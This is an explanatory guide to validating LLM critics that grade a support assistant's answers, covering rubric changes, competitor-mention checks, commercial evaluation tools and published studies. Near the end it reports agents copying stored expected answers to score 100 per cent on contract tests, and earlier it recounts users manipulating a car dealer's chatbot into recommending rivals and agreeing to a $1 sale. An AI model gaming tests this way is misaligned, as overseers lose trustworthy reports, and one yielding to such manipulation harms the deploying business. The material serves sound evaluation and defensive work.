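| New wording with the same meaning, separate calls | Verdicts on that criterion | That criterion on the fixed set, with the existing human labels |
| New wording with a new meaning | The correct verdicts themselves | New human labels, then the critic |
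| Any edit to a prompt that covers the whole rubric | Verdicts on every criterion | All four criteria |
| New examples, or a different number of levels | Agreement, severity and halo | The affected criteria, and the correlations between them |
| New model or version | All of these, and refusals | All four criteria, and the alteration test |
| New way of calling the same model | Random variation | The fixed set, judged twice |

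The company should compare individual verdicts as well as totals whenever it changes the critic. Suppose it moves to a new version and uses it to rejudge 200 labelled answers. The citation verdict changes on 24 of them, from partial to full support on 21 and from full to partial on 3. The staff's labels match the old verdict on 15 of the 24 and the new one on 9.

Agreement with the staff has fallen by 6 answers in 200, or 3 points, which could easily be chance. But the changes split 21 to 3, and a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times if both directions were equally likely. The new critic is more lenient about missing conditions, so the share of fully supported citations on the company's dashboard would rise by 9 points without any improvement in the assistant.

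Some of the 24 changes may be random, so Tallyboard should also judge the 200 answers twice with each version. If 20 verdicts differ between the old version's two runs, the update didn't cause most of the 24 changes. The company can run both versions on new answers for a few weeks and start a new trend line when it retires the old version.

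## Competitor mentions: name lists, constructed tests and incidents

Applying Tallyboard's competitor criterion takes more than a name search. A program can find the word "Gridmark" without a critic, but finding names reliably is harder than it looks, and the verdict also depends on who raised the name and what the answer does with it.

### Where name matching goes wrong

Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, counted how often three AI systems named 50 brands in 3,614 answers to business questions. The first version of the study searched for each name as a string of letters, ignoring capitalization. It found the consulting firm EY in 2,912 answers, mostly because "ey" occurs in words such as "they" and "key". After Żatuchin required whole words and added rules on capitalization and context, EY's count fell to 437 answers and its rank fell from first to sixth among ten consulting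 firms.

In one sample of ordinary answers, two language models accepted all 300 of the corrected program's matches. In another, the program found 278 of 282 mentions. Żatuchin's own check of these labels was still pending. But the program was right on only 6 of 20 sentences written to make it fail. A team needs real answers to measure how often a check fails and constructed sentences to find out what makes it fail.

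All four missed mentions referred to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, in answers that didn't contain the word "Amazon". Żatuchin had left AWS off the list because the study was about Amazon's shop. Tallyboard would face a similar choice if Gridmark's owner also sold a calendar app.

Some brand names are also ordinary words. Guardrails AI's *Competitor Check*, a tool that flags names on a list, comes with an example in which Apple is a competitor. The tool passes "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree" and flags "Apple just released a new iPhone." A simple case-sensitive search would also get both right, so a sentence that begins "Apple pie" would be a better test.

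### Naming, comparing, recommending and disparaging

An answer can name a competitor without recommending it. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) counts every appearance of a name equally, whether it is in a recommendation, a negative remark or a web address. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) counts a brand as recommended only if the answer presents it as an option that the user could choose, use, buy, consider or prefer. Confident AI, which makes testing software, has separate tests for discussing competitors and for discrediting them.

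LLM critics don't always agree on these distinctions. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini extracted brands from the same answers. Of the brands that at least one critic labelled as recommended, only 65 to 67 per cent were labelled that way by both. Agreement was no better for brands mentioned in any way (62 to 69 per cent), although finding a name should be easier. The study counted only brands on which both critics agreed, which reduces false alarms but misses more mentions.

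A policy also has to state which of these acts it bans. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks for online shops, allows for tasks that prohibit other companies' brands, require them, permit them under conditions, or limit how often they appear. Promptfoo's *Competitors Plugin* generates questions meant to get an assistant to mention or praise competitors, such as "Is Walmart the best place to buy electronics?" It is meant to disallow every mention by default, but a setting permits factual, neutral comparisons without endorsement. However, the default criteria in its documentation list only endorsement, so a team should try a neutral mention to see which rule the tool applies.

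Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* includes a sample prompt for blocking competitor mentions. It flags customers who ask for a comparison, a recommendation or help moving to a competitor, including competitors not on the list. It does not flag customers who use a competitor's product alongside the company's product and only want help with the company's product.

This sample prompt checks only the customer's message. It would pass "Can I export my board to a spreadsheet?", and the assistant could then mention Gridmark in an unchecked answer. A company can also have the critic check answers, but the critic then receives only the answer's text. That text doesn't show whether the customer named Gridmark first, so the critic couldn't apply Tallyboard's rule.

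### The Chevrolet dealer's chatbot

In December 2023, users got the chatbot of a car dealer, Chevrolet of Watsonville, to recommend rival makes. The Autopian described a long conversation in which the chatbot appeared to recommend the Ford F-150, and Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* also reported this. According to DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023), the chatbot recommended a Tesla Model 3 to another user who asked for an American-made luxury sedan with fast charging and self-driving features.

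That request named no brand, so a search for competitors' names would have missed the customer's message but caught the recommendation of "Tesla" in the answer. A company that checks only one side of the conversation should therefore check the answers.

The incident is better known for the chatbot's agreement to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, which AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* dates to 18 December 2023. Most of the evidence is conversations that users posted, and some of these users were trying to make the chatbot misbehave. Gizmodo Australia quoted the head of FullPath, which supplied the chatbot, as saying that they had been "at it for hours" and that the chatbot had resisted many attempts. The posts show that the chatbot could recommend a competitor, but not how often it did so to ordinary customers.

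### Loyalty to the company and honesty to the customer

A rule on competitor mentions can conflict with a customer's request for an honest comparison. The security company Mend offers a test, also called *Competitor Check*, that favours the company deploying the chatbot. The chatbot may acknowledge competitors and admit that the company's product lacks a feature, but it must never suggest switching, even where the competitor's advantage is "factual or evident". If a question favours the competitor, the chatbot should change the subject to the features of the company's product or politely decline to compare.

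*DarkBench* (2025), which tests chatbots for dark patterns (designs that manipulate users), applies nearly the opposite standard. It counts steering a comparison towards the model's own brand as brand bias, so an answer that passes Mend's test could fail this one.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes that a general assistant should compare brands neutrally because it has no reason to favour one seller. Companies that want to sell should use a separate agent that openly acts for them and has verified facts about their products. By that standard, Tallyboard's assistant may favour Tallyboard if customers know whom it represents, but it still shouldn't mislead them.

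*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier study of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when the operator gently nudged them to. In its own tests, the most effective user request cut such recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. These experiments concerned sponsorship, and a customer may find it harder to get around a ban on naming competitors, because a comparison table is of little use if the assistant can't include the other products.

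Tallyboard can reduce the conflict by requiring the assistant to be frank about the product's limits. A customer with 30,000 rows who learns that the export stops at 10,000 knows to look elsewhere, even if the assistant never mentions Gridmark. Mend's rule would also allow this answer.

### A policy for Tallyboard

The wording suggested earlier for this criterion covers only naming. Tallyboard can cover the other acts with separate questions, in the same way as for tone, and fail the answer if it breaks any of the rules:

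| Act | What counts | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | The answer uses a competitor's name or a description that fits only one competitor. | Allowed if the customer named it first, or if the answer needs it to explain a listed integration. |
| Comparing | The answer states how the competitor's product differs from Tallyboard. | Allowed if the customer asked, using only facts from the company's comparison page. |
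| Recommending | The answer advises the customer to use or consider the competitor, or calls it the better choice. | Never allowed. |
| Disparaging | The answer criticises the competitor beyond the facts on the comparison page. | Never allowed. |

Integrations are an exception because a competitor can also be a partner. If Tallyboard can synchronise boards with Gridmark, a customer who asks which products Tallyboard works with should get a complete list.

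Comparing and recommending are the hardest to separate. "Gridmark exports 50,000 rows and Tallyboard 10,000" gives no advice, but it will persuade a customer with 30,000 rows to choose Gridmark. Under the policy, such facts count as a comparison. A company that prefers Mend's stricter rule would have to ban them, because they imply the customer might be better off elsewhere.

### A list first, then a critic

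A check can combine a search with a critic:

1. A program searches each answer for competitors' names and aliases. Protect AI's *Ban Competitors Scanner* recommends a list with official names, common abbreviations and variations, and subsidiaries or associated brands. Tallyboard should add product names and likely misspellings. The search can afford false alarms, since the critic will read every match.
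2. The critic receives the matched answer with the whole conversation, the policy, the list of integrations and the comparison page. It answers the four questions in the policy.

The search saves money because the critic judges only the answers that name another product, which were 400 of 5,000 in the invented traffic used earlier. But it misses competitors that aren't on the list, nicknames, and descriptions such as "our biggest rival". Protect AI's scanner uses a model to pick out organisations and checks only those against the list, so it could also miss a listed name such as "Gridmark" if the model doesn't recognise it as an organisation.

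The only published figures for this kind of search come from a company that sells a detector. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, introduced in February 2025, compares the company's own detector with tools from Google and Microsoft. Its detector caught 82 per cent of competitor mentions and had an F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate, of 0.665. These figures imply a precision of about 56 per cent, so nearly half of its flags were false alarms. The Google and Microsoft tools raised almost no false alarms but missed more than half of the mentions. Guardrails AI's detector is the better choice for a first stage because it misses fewer mentions. The company does not state on its results page who labelled the texts, and it tested only whether detectors could find where a competitor is named.

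The critic can misread a match, for example by taking a comparison for a recommendation, and it can't catch violations the search missed. If the search finds 95 per cent of violations and the critic recognises 90 per cent of those, together they catch 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.90). Tallyboard should therefore have people read a random sample of the unmatched answers and add any new names they find to the list.

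A search and a model can make different mistakes, as a related task shows. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) compared an LLM with a simple rule for finding wrong brand labels on 500 Amazon listings. The rule flagged every product whose title didn't contain the manufacturer's name. Only the LLM was right on 146 listings, only the rule on 39, and both were wrong on 43. The LLM could often match a brand to the company that owned it, which the rule couldn't do from the title. The 39 listings suggest that a critic can also clear an answer that the search correctly flagged.

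When the check finds a violation, deleting the sentence may do more harm than good. Guardrails AI's *Check if a competitor is named* offers this option. Deletion would fix the Tallyboard answer, since only the last sentence mentions Gridmark. But if a customer asked how to move boards over from Gridmark, it could remove the first step of the instructions.

### Nine test answers

Suppose Tallyboard's list contains Gridmark and a second invented competitor called Pivot. Gridmark is a listed integration, and the comparison page gives its export limit as 50,000 rows. The company can test its check on these answers:

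| Customer's question | Answer to judge | Does the search match? | Expected verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I export my board to a spreadsheet? | "Yes. Open Settings and choose Export; it handles up to 10,000 rows. If you need more, Gridmark does it better." | Yes | Fail: it names and recommends Gridmark unprompted. |
| How do I move my boards over from Gridmark? | "Save them as a file in Gridmark, then choose Import in Tallyboard." | Yes | Pass: the customer named Gridmark, and the steps need the name. |
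| Is Gridmark better for large exports? | "Gridmark exports up to 50,000 rows. Tallyboard exports up to 10,000 on the paid plan." | Yes | Pass: the customer asked, and both facts are on the comparison page. |
| Is Gridmark better for large exports? | "Yes, you should switch to Gridmark for those." | Yes | Fail: the customer's question permits the name but not the advice. |
| Is Gridmark better for large exports? | "Gridmark is a mess and will lose your data." | Yes | Fail: it disparages Gridmark. |
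| Which products does Tallyboard work with? | "It synchronises with Gridmark and most calendars." | Yes | Pass: Gridmark is a listed integration. |
| How do I add up my rows by month? | "Pivot tables in your spreadsheet can do that after you export the board." | Yes | Pass: "Pivot" is an ordinary word here. |
| Can I export 30,000 rows? | "No, but you could use our biggest rival's planner." | No | Fail: it recommends a competitor that it describes but doesn't name. |
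| Can I export 30,000 rows? | "No. The limit is 10,000 rows, on the paid plan." | No | Pass: it states Tallyboard's own limit. |

A search that failed every answer with a match would get only four of the nine right. If a perfect critic then judged the matches, the check would get eight right, because the search would not send the critic the answer about "our biggest rival". The three answers to the question about large exports are especially useful because they use the same name and differ only in what they do with it.

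These cases test the check, whereas the questions from Promptfoo and Mend test the assistant. For the assistant, each test question should come with a statement of what a good answer contains. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, do this for questions that involve several company policies at once. Each question has a "handling contract", a set R of things the answer must do and a set F of things it must avoid. If H is the set of things the answer actually does, it is wrong when

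R ⊈ H or F ∩ H ≠ ∅

An answer fails if it omits something required (R) or includes something forbidden (F). For the customer leaving Gridmark, R would contain the import steps and F would contain recommending or disparaging Gridmark. "I can't discuss other products" avoids everything in F but leaves out the steps, so under Tallyboard's rubric it passes on competitors and fails on relevance.

Such one-sided failures are common. Liu and colleagues tested five models on 900 questions that combined policies from 30 invented companies and on matching single-policy questions. The models failed 2 to 4 per cent of the single-policy questions but 16 to 49 per cent of the combined ones. An LLM judged the answers, so the exact rates depend on its accuracy. Tallyboard should still include questions in which the competitor policy applies alongside another duty, such as helping a customer to import data.

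### What a comparison with human labels should measure

No published study appears to compare this kind of check with people's judgments of whether an answer breaks a competitor policy. The existing figures concern names or agreement between critics. A useful study would use real conversations and have at least two people label each answer from the written policy before seeing the critic's verdict. How often the labelers agreed with each other would show whether the line between comparing and recommending is clear enough to enforce.

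The study should report the catch rate and the false alarms separately for each act and each stage. If most violations in the set were blatant recommendations, the results wouldn't show whether the critic recognises disparagement. If each rate needs about 35 true cases for a margin of ten points, as in the earlier calculation for rare events, the four acts need about 140 cases in total, though one answer can supply several. The sample must also include answers without a match.

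Judging the same answers under different policies, such as a ban on all mentions of competitors and a ban only on recommending them, would also help. A neutral comparison violates the first policy but not the second, so a critic that returned the same verdict under both would not be applying the policy.

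## Rubric evaluation in products and deployed services

A company can use one of several existing tools instead of building its own critic. These tools send the company's answers to a language model with a rubric and collect the verdicts. Their documentation explains how the critic works, but the company still needs human labels to check whether the verdicts on its own answers are right.

### Three tools compared

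Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers language models, has built-in criteria such as relevance and professional tone. With IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, a platform for AI agents, and the testing tool promptfoo, whose competitor plugin came up earlier, the customer writes the criteria:

| | Amazon Bedrock, built-in criteria | IBM watsonx Orchestrate, custom rubrics | Promptfoo, llm-rubric |
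|---|---|---|---|
| What the critic sees | The question and the answer, with a reference answer for some criteria | The conversation and an expected answer or description | The answer and the rubric, with the question only if the user inserts it |
| Scale | Mostly five levels in words, which the tool converts to numbers | Pass or fail | A score from 0 to 1 and a pass-or-fail verdict |
| Calls | A separate prompt for each criterion | A separate judgement for each criterion | One call for each rubric text, which can contain several criteria |
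| Human validation | Left to the customer, who can order human ratings separately | None described | None described |

AWS's documentation page *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0* gives the full prompts that Bedrock uses when that model is the judge. The relevance prompt tells the model to rate how much of the answer is relevant, and the top level requires every part to be relevant. Tallyboard's criterion covers only whether the answer addresses the question. The export answer passes under Tallyboard's rubric, but its remark about Gridmark might lower its rating by a level on Bedrock.

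The criteria in the tone prompt are correct spelling and a neutral to friendly, moderately formal style, as in a company memo. The prompt doesn't mention an offer of further help, so the export answer would probably get the top level from Bedrock and level 2 from Tallyboard. Two criteria with the same name can therefore measure different things, so a company should read the prompt before relying on the score.

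AWS says it publishes the prompts so that people who aren't scientists can understand the scores. Publishing the prompts also lets customers find mistakes in them. The prompt for judging correctness without a reference answer includes an instruction for the critic to compare the answer with a reference response, but doesn't supply one. The tone prompt refers to a rating of "Yes, no editing is needed", which isn't one of the five options.

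Customers can also write their own judge prompts and scales for Bedrock. AWS's announcement, *Amazon Bedrock RAG and Model Evaluations now support custom metrics* (2025), gives brand voice as an example. Tallyboard would need this option to judge answers on its house style and its policy on competitors.

IBM's tool averages the pass-or-fail verdicts into an overall score. An answer that fails only Tallyboard's competitor criterion would still score 0.75, so a company that wants to block such answers has to use the individual verdict. One of IBM's example criteria asks whether the agent followed "proper security and eligibility procedures". This criterion combines two requirements, and the critic can't judge either without a description of the procedures. Another criterion requires references to official policy documents but doesn't check whether they support the answer.

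In promptfoo, the default grading model depends on which providers' API keys the user has. According to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, an OpenAI key selects GPT-5 and an Anthropic key selects Claude Sonnet 5. Two developers at Tallyboard could therefore run the same test file with different grading models, and one may grade more harshly than the other. The company should name the model in the file. If it wants the score to affect whether an answer passes, it should also set a minimum score, because otherwise an answer with a "pass" verdict passes even with a score of 0.

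In its 2025 announcement *Amazon Bedrock Model Evaluation LLM-as-a-judge is now generally available*, AWS promises "human-like evaluation quality at lower cost". The page with the judge prompts gives no figure for the judge's agreement with people on any criterion. AWS also offers a separate human evaluation service, staffed by either the customer's employees or people AWS manages. Tallyboard could use that service to get human labels for its own answers.

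### Customer-service chats at Alibaba

Alibaba has used a critic on real customer-service chats and checked its judgments against people's. In August 2024, it ran a randomised experiment on its shopping platform Taobao in which an AI agent answered routine questions while a human worker supervised and could take over. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the experiment, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats.

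The researchers used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to score workers' messages in 7,541 chats for how much effort the workers made after taking over. This part of the study therefore evaluates the model as a critic of human replies, and it might do better or worse on an AI agent's replies.

The rubric scored empathy as 1 for a mechanical reply, 2 for general or templated empathy, and 3 for empathy that fitted the situation. With early versions of the prompt, the critic scored politeness as empathy, so the researchers added a rule that a standard apology alone doesn't count as high empathy. They also added scored examples and told the critic to score low when a chat contained little evidence.

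Two trained research assistants then labelled a random sample of 500 chats for each measure. They didn't see the critic's verdicts, and they settled their own disagreements by discussion. The critic also judged the customer's mood and urgency, and the researchers validated those verdicts in the same way:

| Measure | Levels | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's empathy | 3 | 95.0% | 0.88 |
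| Worker's information seeking | 3 | 92.2% | 0.86 |
| Worker's solutions | 3 | 93.4% | 0.87 |
| Worker's proactivity | 2 | 95.0% | 0.90 |
| Customer's mood at the start | 5 | 91.1% | 0.84 |
| Customer's urgency at the start | 3 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Customer's mood during the chat | 5 | 87.4% | 0.82 |

The kappa for empathy is much higher than in the research on empathy ratings described earlier, where even experts often agreed only moderately. The assistants worked from the same rubric and examples as the critic, which probably explains much of the difference. The result shows that people and a critic can apply Alibaba's definition of empathy in nearly the same way, but not that customers would agree with the definition. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the two assistants agreed before their discussion, so there is no human baseline.

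The empathy figures also imply that one level was very common. If the kappa is unweighted, the agreement expected by chance is (0.95 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or about 58 per cent. If the critic and the assistants also used the three levels similarly, roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the chats got that most common level. That leaves perhaps 140 of the 500 chats for the other two levels, and the overall figures don't show how well the critic recognised each of them.

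The published disagreements show that the human label isn't always the better one. One customer asked why a payment function had worked for a first order but not for later ones. The critic labeled this slightly negative, and the assistants labeled it neutral. Another customer asked, "Hello, why can I not use the red envelopes?" (a kind of promotion). The critic labeled this neutral, and the assistants labeled it slightly negative. The rubric lists "Why can I not order?" as slightly negative, so the critic seems to have been right about the first message and wrong about the second. Wang and colleagues count both as errors by the critic.

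The critic was also consistent across ten repeated runs on 500 chats for each of its uses, with a kappa above 0.90 on every measure. A second Qwen model agreed with the first, with a kappa above 0.80.

An empathy score doesn't measure customer satisfaction, even when agreement on empathy is good. Workers' empathy scores were similar whether they took over from the AI agent because of a technical problem or because software had detected that the customer was frustrated. Customer ratings after technical takeovers did not clearly differ from those for matched chats that people had handled from the start, but ratings after takeovers for frustration were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale. Those customers may have been rating their trouble with the AI agent as well as the worker's replies.

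### Legal answers judged against expert answers

Alibaba used one rubric for every chat. At the information company Thomson Reuters, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, built a critic called DeCE that uses different criteria for each legal question. It takes them from an answer written by a legal expert, who marks which information is required and which is merely helpful. DeCE works in four steps:

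1. A model turns the required information into a checklist.
2. The critic decides which items on the checklist the answer satisfies. Their share is the recall.
3. A model splits the answer into elements, such as a legal rule or a cited case.
4. The critic decides which elements the expert's whole answer supports. Their share is the precision.

An answer that satisfies 3 of 4 checklist items has a recall of 0.75. If the expert's answer supports 4 of its 6 elements, its precision is 0.67. Yu and colleagues combine the two in an F2 score, which gives recall more weight:

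F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Here that comes to 0.73.

Four legal experts checked 100 answers by five models to 20 questions, judging precision and recall themselves. They also gave a single grade from 0 to 4 to GPT-4o's answers to the full set of 224 questions. The table shows how closely each automatic score correlated with both kinds of expert judgement:

| Automatic score | Correlation with experts' F2 | Correlation with experts' single grade |
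|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared words) | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L (shared words) | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| One overall score from an LLM | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| RAGChecker (compares claims) | 0.38 | – |
| GPTScore (LLM, precision and recall) | 0.48 | – |
| DeCE | 0.78 | 0.46 |

DeCE clearly does best in the first column, the result Yu and colleagues emphasise. In the second column, which appears only in an appendix, the simple overall score does better. Each method agreed best with experts who had judged in the same way. A company that wants to know what an answer leaves out has good reason to prefer DeCE, but these results don't show that DeCE better predicts an expert's overall opinion.

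DeCE's advantage in the first column comes from recall, where its correlation with the experts was 0.80, against 0.56 for GPTScore. On precision, both reached 0.69. The critic has a checklist of what the answer must contain, but the precision check is limited by what the expert happened to write. If a lawyer cites a valid case that isn't in the expert's answer, DeCE would count it as unsupported. Only one expert judged each answer, so the study can't show how DeCE's agreement with an expert compares with the agreement between two lawyers.

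The experts also reviewed all 979 checklist items that the model had written. They changed 117, rejected 7 and added 20. Only 54.5 per cent of the questions had a checklist that needed no changes. One checklist required either of two named court cases, and the experts allowed any other relevant case. As with the citation labels at TREC, people who edit a model's draft may accept things they wouldn't have written themselves.

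*Thomson* (2026), a later report that evaluates legal answers with DeCE, repeats the correlations of 0.78 and 0.35. The 2025 study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the critic, so a team that uses another model needs to measure the agreement again.

Tallyboard could use DeCE on a fixed set of test questions. If the expert answer to the export question included both the steps and the paid-plan limit, the checklist would show when a response omitted the limit. But DeCE can't judge responses to live questions that have no expert answer, and its precision and recall don't measure tone.

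### Criteria that change during grading

People who are still deciding what they want may change their criteria as they grade. Shankar and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), when nine practitioners who had built products on language models tried EvalGen. This tool suggests criteria, writes checks for each one as code or as prompts for an LLM judge, and selects the checks that best match the user's grades.

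The standard task was to check lists of well-known people and organisations that GPT-3.5 had extracted from tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes with the tool and gave each list a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

For example, two participants required the extracted names to be proper nouns. At first they rejected any list with an exception, but after seeing more lists they wanted to accept those in which most entries were proper nouns. One of them twice gave a thumbs down to an output they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so those labels no longer recorded their opinion.

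Two people can also mean different things by the same criterion. Participants agreed that the lists should contain no hashtags. One wanted "Nike" left out if the tweet had only "#Nike", while another wanted it listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the symbol and so matched only the second person's grades.

A fixed set of labels can therefore contain two different standards. Suppose Tallyboard's staff label 200 answers for tone as pass or fail. For the first 100, they fail every answer that doesn't offer further help. They then decide that a short, direct answer doesn't need an offer, and apply the new rule to the other 100. In each half, 30 answers are affected by the change. Compare two critics, each of which applies one of the rules perfectly:

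| Critic | First 100 labels | Last 100 labels | All 200 | All 200 after relabelling by the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the old rule | 100 | 70 | 85% | 70% |
| Applies the new rule | 70 | 100 | 85% | 100% |

The critics score equally well against the original labels, although only one of them does what the company now wants. The 200 labels follow a mixture of rules, so no critic that applies a single rule consistently could match them all, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't help. The staff have to relabel the first 100 answers under the current rule.

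The company can avoid some of this work by using the first batch only to settle the wording, then labelling a new set for validation. Relabelling some early answers near the end of labelling, as suggested earlier for tone, will show whether the criterion is still changing.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. Their study was too short and too small, with nine participants, to test this, but it suggests caution when a new version of an assistant makes new kinds of mistakes. Even good old labels may not cover those mistakes, so people need to read some new answers without the rubric in mind.

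Changing "all" to "most" in a criterion may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may allow a fault just because it is common in the model's answers. In the second case, the pass rate rises although the product hasn't improved. Tallyboard should record the reason for each change along with the new wording.

### Failures outside the critic

The software around a critic and its labels can produce a wrong score even when both are good. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) describes eleven kinds of failure from several months of running systems that improve prompts automatically. The systems worked on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality.

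In one early prototype, a critic rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the critic's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. The prototype kept whichever prompt had the smallest mean absolute error, the average distance between the critic's ratings and the reference scores. In one rewrite, the second model replaced the rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the critic returned prose without scores, and the program that read its replies filled in a 3 for everything. This lowered the error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the prototype kept the broken prompt, and only a human check uncovered the problem.

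For example, suppose people rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the critic rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The critic ranks the programs correctly but scores each one level too high, so its mean error is 1. Giving every program a 3 would reduce the mean error to 0.5, but the scores would no longer show which programs are better. Kappa would have revealed the constant score, and a count of unreadable replies would have revealed it even sooner.

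Promptfoo handles this case more safely. If the critic's reply has neither a verdict nor a valid score, the test fails, and reversing a criterion into a "must not" rule doesn't turn the error into a pass. A team should still count these failures separately.

Wahi describes three other failures that didn't start with the critic:

- A new prompt asked for a list of findings instead of a single data object. The agent complied and its classifications were correct, but the scoring program couldn't read the list. Depending on the set-up, the run stopped or the agent scored 0 per cent.
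- A program that imported human labels marked contract clauses as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. An agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses then appeared to be wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from its prompt.
- Agents with access to files found stored results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. They scored 100 per cent on 47 contract cases. Without access to the files, the same agent set-up scored 68.1 per cent.

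A badly written test case exposed the copying. To pass, an agent had to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest analysis would produce that result, yet the agents passed. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Case reports like this one can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is. Wahi recorded failures that came up during other work, and warns against inferring frequencies from the list. The automatic checks logged 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of prompt changes, but nobody knows how many bad changes they missed. All the models came from one family, and outsiders can't rerun the tests because the systems are private.

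The report is also weak evidence about which remedies work. Asking the critic for its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 23 to 28 of 54 code directories, and Wahi considers this the most effective change to the critic. But the original prompt had already matched 25, and each figure comes from a single run. People had scored only 15 of the directories, and a model adjusted to imitate their scores had labelled the other 39, so most of the comparison is between two models. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found a slight advantage for asking for the score first.

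The software failures are easier to verify, because a team can reproduce them on purpose. Tallyboard could run these tests before trusting its scores:

| What Tallyboard feeds into its system | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A critic's reply with no verdict | The program records an error and leaves the score empty. |
| Correct verdicts in an unexpected format | The program reads them or records a format error, without failing the answer. |
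| A human label that contradicts the reviewer's comment | The import program sends the label back for review. |
| A critic prompt with the rubric removed | The program rejects the prompt before it compares any scores. |
| A test question with an impossible expected answer | The assistant fails. A pass means that it may have had access to the expected answers. |

The company can repeat these tests whenever it changes the software, and none of them needs new human labels.
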